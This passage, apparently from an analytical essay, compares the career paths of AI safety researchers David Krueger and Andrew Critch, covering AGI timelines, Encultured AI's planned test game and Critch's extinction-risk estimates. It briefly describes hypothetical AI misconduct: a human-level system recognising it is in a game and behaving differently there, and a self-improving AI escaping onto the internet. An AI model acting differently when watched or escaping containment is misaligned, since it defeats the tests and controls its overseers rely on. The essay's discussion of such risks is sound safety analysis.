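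His forecasts are worse news for students. On his longer window for people who have yet to begin a PhD, a student who starts in autumn 2026 would wait until at least 2036 to benefit from the degree, several years after he expects superhuman AI. His old pessimism about short timelines still counts against industry, because it suggests that little can be done inside a company either, but it doesn't justify a doctorate that would be useful too late. By Krueger's reasoning, a new student who shares his forecast should have doubts about both academia and industry.

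Progress at the companies gives some support to shorter timelines. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. That was up from under 1% in February, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The estimate is Anthropic's own and relies on ratings by its own models, and humans still supervised the work. It also doesn't directly show how soon AI will surpass people at everything. But if AI systems can take over a large part of research in months, a plan that depends on training people for four years and waiting for them to train others is probably too slow. One of Krueger's commenters had predicted something like this in 2021.

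The forecasts assume that nobody intervenes, and Krueger has spent 2026 trying to get governments to intervene. In 2021 he treated timelines mostly as something to predict, but he now thinks people can change them. He told Mattila that if governments got rid of advanced AI and the means of producing it, researchers could use the time to work out the technical and social questions properly. A moratorium would therefore give professors back the years they need. Krueger thinks the world has about five years if the race to superintelligence continues, but he hopes that in ten years people will look back on that race much as they now look back on slavery.

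## Andrew Critch's move from Berkeley to Encultured AI

In 2021, the year Krueger started as a professor, Critch left his full-time job at CHAI and founded Encultured AI with Nick Hay. They set it up as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally committed to a public purpose. By spring 2022 Critch was its full-time chief executive and worked at CHAI about one day a week, a schedule he says he still keeps. He also spends about half a day a week volunteering for other projects, including the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit he founded to help research groups with their operations.

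In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (October 2024), Critch explained why he started a company. He wrote that it took him most of the years from 2012 to 2021 to realise that he should be working on "for-profit feedback loops", meaning businesses that grow by making things that help people, and that can change whole industries as they grow. Before that he had tried to build and finance a community of people aware of the problem of controlling AI, and had then turned to research. Around 2016 he concluded that dangers involving many AI systems and many parties would be even more neglected than the danger from a single system, because they are harder to pin down. He doesn't complain in the post about CHAI or academic life, so saying that either drove him out would be a guess.

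### His advice to junior researchers

Critch's closest equivalent to Krueger's essay is the advice in Rob Bensinger's 2018 post, *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*. Critch wrote the advice in an email thread, and Bensinger published it with his permission.

Critch worried about people telling anyone who cares about AI safety to go into capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, so that they will be around to help make the systems safe. His concern was that these recruits would feel pressure to pretend, to themselves or others, that their work was relevant to safety, not that they would speed up AI or fail to change a company's culture. Companies and university departments would fill up with people who seemed to care, and everyone would feel safer than they should. He also thought that the urge to "stand nearby" led people to start new competitors,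 which makes races worse.

Critch compared this with climate science, where a researcher may study the roots of an obscure tree and call it work on climate change without being able to explain how it would help. He had more respect for scientists who had estimated their own chances of finding a bacterium that could safely remove carbon from the air. He was happy for society to pay for the study of roots, as long as nobody mistook it for preventing climate change.

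In all of this, Critch was suggesting how to advise others. He didn't want to discourage someone already worried about AI from going into capabilities research. He wrote that such a person should get into a good graduate school and first learn whatever helps them understand safety, without worrying about whether they are contributing yet. Once able to contribute, they should turn to research that others in the field would find useful. He recommended academia as a place to learn but didn't say whether a trained researcher should stay there. His warning about false security applies to a professor as much as to a company employee.

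One commenter doubted that capabilities and safety are so easy to separate. Getting machine learning to work with less data looks like capabilities research, but it could also make it easier to teach a system what people value.

### A video game for testing AI

Encultured AI set out to build a platform for AI safety experiments, with environments and tasks, and tools for making more of both. *Announcing Encultured AI* revealed in August 2022 that the platform would be a video game.

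Many people would play in a shared world, sometimes joined by an experimental AI system. The system might spoil the game by wrecking things or by slowly changing the players' culture in ways they disliked. Either would be a sign that the system shouldn't act on its own in the real world. If the game became successful enough, the founders hoped to challenge the top AI laboratories to have their systems play it in a way that people would end up endorsing.

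The company needed people to enjoy the game in order to grow. Its research needed this too, because a world where lots of people are having fun in different ways gives an AI system many chances to get something wrong. The founders therefore expected the incentive to attract players to fit their long-term aims. They promised to keep the game open to experiments however the product developed, and to reward players for finding ways to avoid violence. They also promised not to create characters that could suffer, and to prevent a self-improving AI from forming inside the game and escaping onto the internet, though they thought such an escape extremely unlikely with the technology of the time.

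The founders didn't think a game could save the world. They thought moving humanity from an unsafe path to a safe one would take more control over the world than they wanted, and they hoped to be one of many companies using AI to benefit people.

One commenter argued that the test wouldn't work on the systems that mattered most. Any AI system with human-level abilities would realise that it was in a game, because ordinary players would make no effort to hide this, and its behaviour there might then be unrelated to its behaviour elsewhere. Letting in only a few experts could keep the secret, but would make it hard to collect enough training data. This argument is a good reason not to trust a system just because it plays well, but a weaker objection to using the game to reject systems, since a system that ruins the game for everybody is probably not ready for anything more serious. Another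 commenter thought it dangerous to release a new model among the public, and wanted the company to admit only models it had already vetted carefully.

Others doubted that the founders could make a game. One commenter, who had been part of several failed amateur projects, thought there was about an 80% chance that they would be shocked by the difficulty and give up within a year. This commenter suggested building AI for existing studios' games instead, and complained that Encultured wasn't advertising for a game designer. Another reader pointed out that the team already included a game developer.

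By 2024 the company had dropped the game and turned to healthcare. A reader asked Critch for a post-mortem and wanted to know whether another team should take up the idea. In his October 2024 post he described the game as a stage between his theoretical research and his work in healthcare, but he didn't explain why it ended. The pessimists may have been right about the difficulty, or the founders may have found something they preferred.

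The same reader wondered whether healthcare had anything to do with the original plan. It had nearly been the founders' first choice in August 2022. They thought products such as prosthetic limbs would make them deal directly with people's wellbeing, and that powerful countries weren't particularly scared of each other's progress in medicine. But privacy laws made health data hard to get, which put them off.

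### Extinction by industrial dehumanization

Critch's 2024 argument for healthcare begins with his timelines. He gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2025 and an 80% chance of arriving before the end of 2029. It didn't arrive in 2025, which is consistent with his forecast. He based the figures on his own study of AI and more than a decade of private forecasting, and he didn't expect debate to change his mind. The figures are therefore hard for others to check, but they are close to Krueger's more recent forecast of superhuman AI by about 2030.

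Critch thought humanity had about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI. He put 35% on people losing control of one of the first AGI systems, with most of that danger before 2030. He put another 50% on a slower process he called "industrial dehumanization", in which people survive the arrival of AGI but gradually hand the economy over to machines. He thought most of this danger would fall between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

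Critch divided the economy into two parts. The machine economy consists of industries that machines need, such as mining, construction, manufacturing and freight. The human economy consists of industries that serve people and not machines, such as healthcare, agriculture, education and entertainment. Once AGI can do every kind of human work, machines can run the machine economy for each other, without people as workers or customers. He expected intense competition to push the world in this direction. The human economy would wither, and pollution, the exhaustion of resources or armed conflict would kill the remaining people.

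Most people would presumably object to this, but Critch thought it could happen anyway because of a minority he called successionists, who accept that machines will replace humanity within their own lifetimes. He expected 1% to 10% of people to tolerate the change and to gain power from it until they died too. Some would care more about their own goals or group than about humanity, and some would think humanity deserved to be replaced. Others would see AI systems as humanity's children, or fall in love with them. After talking to hundreds of colleagues in AI, he thought more than 1% of developers, and maybe as many as 10%, felt this way. Informal conversations are weak evidence for this estimate, but even 1% of the people who build AI could have a lot of influence.

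Critch also didn't think it was enough to make AI systems obedient, because an obedient system would obey a successionist too. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Krueger co-wrote, described a similar danger three months later, but its argument relied more on companies and governments no longer needing people.

Critch has a strong reason, based on his own estimates, to concentrate on the slower danger, dehumanization. The 65% chance that people don't lose control of early AGI consists of a 50% chance of dehumanization and a 15% chance that humanity survives. If those two outcomes stayed in the same proportion, removing all risk of losing control would raise the chance of survival to only about 23%. Removing the risk of dehumanization would raise it to 65%. Critch didn't make this calculation himself, and it leaves out how hard each danger is to reduce.

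### Why healthcare might help

Critch reasoned that because healthcare companies need living patients, industries that care for people would, if rich and powerful, have a commercial interest in lobbying for policies that keep people alive and well. He wanted humanity to act as a special interest group and achieve what economists call "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own interests. He also wanted these industries to take a large enough share of the gains from AI over the following five years or so for people to keep pace with machines.

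Critch thought that social movements and laws requiring human involvement in industry could help too, but that the effective altruism movement had neglected business. As an example of a product's influence, he argued that the release of GPT-4 in ChatGPT did far more to raise awareness of AGI than everything written about it for policymakers. This shows that products can change opinion quickly, but not that healthcare companies would use their influence as he hopes. They might well lobby for cheaper automation instead.

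Critch preferred healthcare to the other human industries partly because it does good straight away. It is also a demanding place to work on alignment, because a system that looks after patients has to respect their autonomy and informed consent. He also thought the United States and China would be less alarmed by large advances in each other's healthcare than in education or entertainment, which a government can use for propaganda.

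He also explained why he didn't work full-time with a big AI laboratory or a government, even though he thought people might lose control of AI sooner than dehumanization could kill them. He still spent one to one and a half days a week on the control problem, through Berkeley and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund he advises. But many more people worked on it than when he had started, and he thought he was good at anticipating problems five or more years ahead. He added that helping people with their health would be rewarding even if humanity didn't survive.

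### Objections and replies

In the comments on *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, a reader asked why extinction would happen slowly. The reader argued that if AI were powerful enough to replace the whole economy, someone would probably use it to kill everyone much faster, on purpose or by accident. Critch replied that his 35% already included any extinction caused by a loss of control, even if it involved dehumanization. He agreed that loss of control was the more likely cause of any extinction complete by 2035. His reply clarifies how he added the probabilities, but the reader was asking about a world where people had solved the control problem, and Critch didn't explain why nobody there would misuse the technology first.

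The same reader asked how humanity could keep regulatory capture without economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch said it couldn't. People have to keep some power over machines to avoid extinction, almost by definition, and in healthcare they still have some as the final consumers. But consumers have power only while they have money to spend, and in a dehumanized economy most would have lost their wages. The plan has to work before then, so it depends on how quickly the human industries can grow in the next few years.

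Another reader thought machines had the advantage of multiplying quickly, which would soon make anything specific to humans too small to matter. On this view, a healthcare industry could double in size and still lose nearly all its influence. Someone else objected that the people with most of the world's power would strongly oppose extinction, so the harder task was to make them see it coming. If so, Critch may have given successionists too much weight, and tools that help people reason and agree could be more useful than a medical company.

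Critch's plan also does badly by the standard he set in 2018, when he was suspicious of research defended on the grounds that X might help with Y, which might help with Z. HealthcareAgents has to succeed as a business, strengthen the healthcare industry and affect regulation before it can make extinction less likely. Critch gave detailed probabilities for the danger but none for how much his company would reduce it. He was open about the uncertainty, though, and wrote that it would be fine if only some of his bets paid off.

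### HealthcareAgents and theMultiplicity.ai

When a reader said the company's website was vague, Critch described the service. A patient hires HealthcareAgents to collect their medical records in one place, research a question about their health and help them prepare good questions for a doctor's appointment. The staff use AI tools they build as they go, but they don't train AI on sensitive patient data. Afterwards the patient can delete their data or come back for more help. Critch also hoped to begin research on extending human life between 2027 and 2030.

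The company appears to be small and still looking for its market. Encultured AI's undated *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare* offers patient advocacy and support for clinicians, mostly to people in the United States. The company was trying out several names in its advertisements, including BayesMed, CureWith and HealWith. MATS's short profile *Andrew Critch* lists HealthcareAgents as the name Encultured now does business under. LessWrong's *Encultured AI (org)* was already out of date when it was last edited in December 2024, because it still listed the platform for safety experiments as the main strategy.

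Critch now also lists himself as chief executive and co-founder of theMultiplicity.ai. Users ask a question once and get answers from several companies' AI models, with a summary of where the answers agree and differ, according to its listing on the software marketplace G2. Plans start at $5 a month after a free trial. It isn't a medical product, and Critch's 2024 argument for healthcare doesn't cover it.

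### A company of one's own

Critch founded a company that uses AI to provide services, and he kept a part-time university post. Krueger didn't consider that option in his 2021 essay.

Krueger worried that a manager in industry might forbid outspoken advocacy. A founder has no manager, but has to please customers and find money, and a full-time chief executive has little time to train researchers. Critch wanted to change an industry, not to have most of his impact through research or students, so a professor's advantage in mentoring mattered less to him than to Krueger.

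Critch expected AGI within about five years but still didn't join a leading AI company, because the problem he had chosen would come after AGI. In the debate over Krueger's post, people treated short timelines mainly as a reason to join one. Someone who shares Critch's forecast but thinks loss of control is the main danger has much more reason to work at an AI lab.

His route may also be difficult to copy. Critch had already helped found several organisations, and his co-founders at HealthcareAgents include Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who created Skype, whereas most new graduates have no partner like him. However, the Survival and Flourishing Fund now gives grants to for-profit companies without taking a share in them, and Critch has asked people with good ideas for businesses in the human industries to start them.
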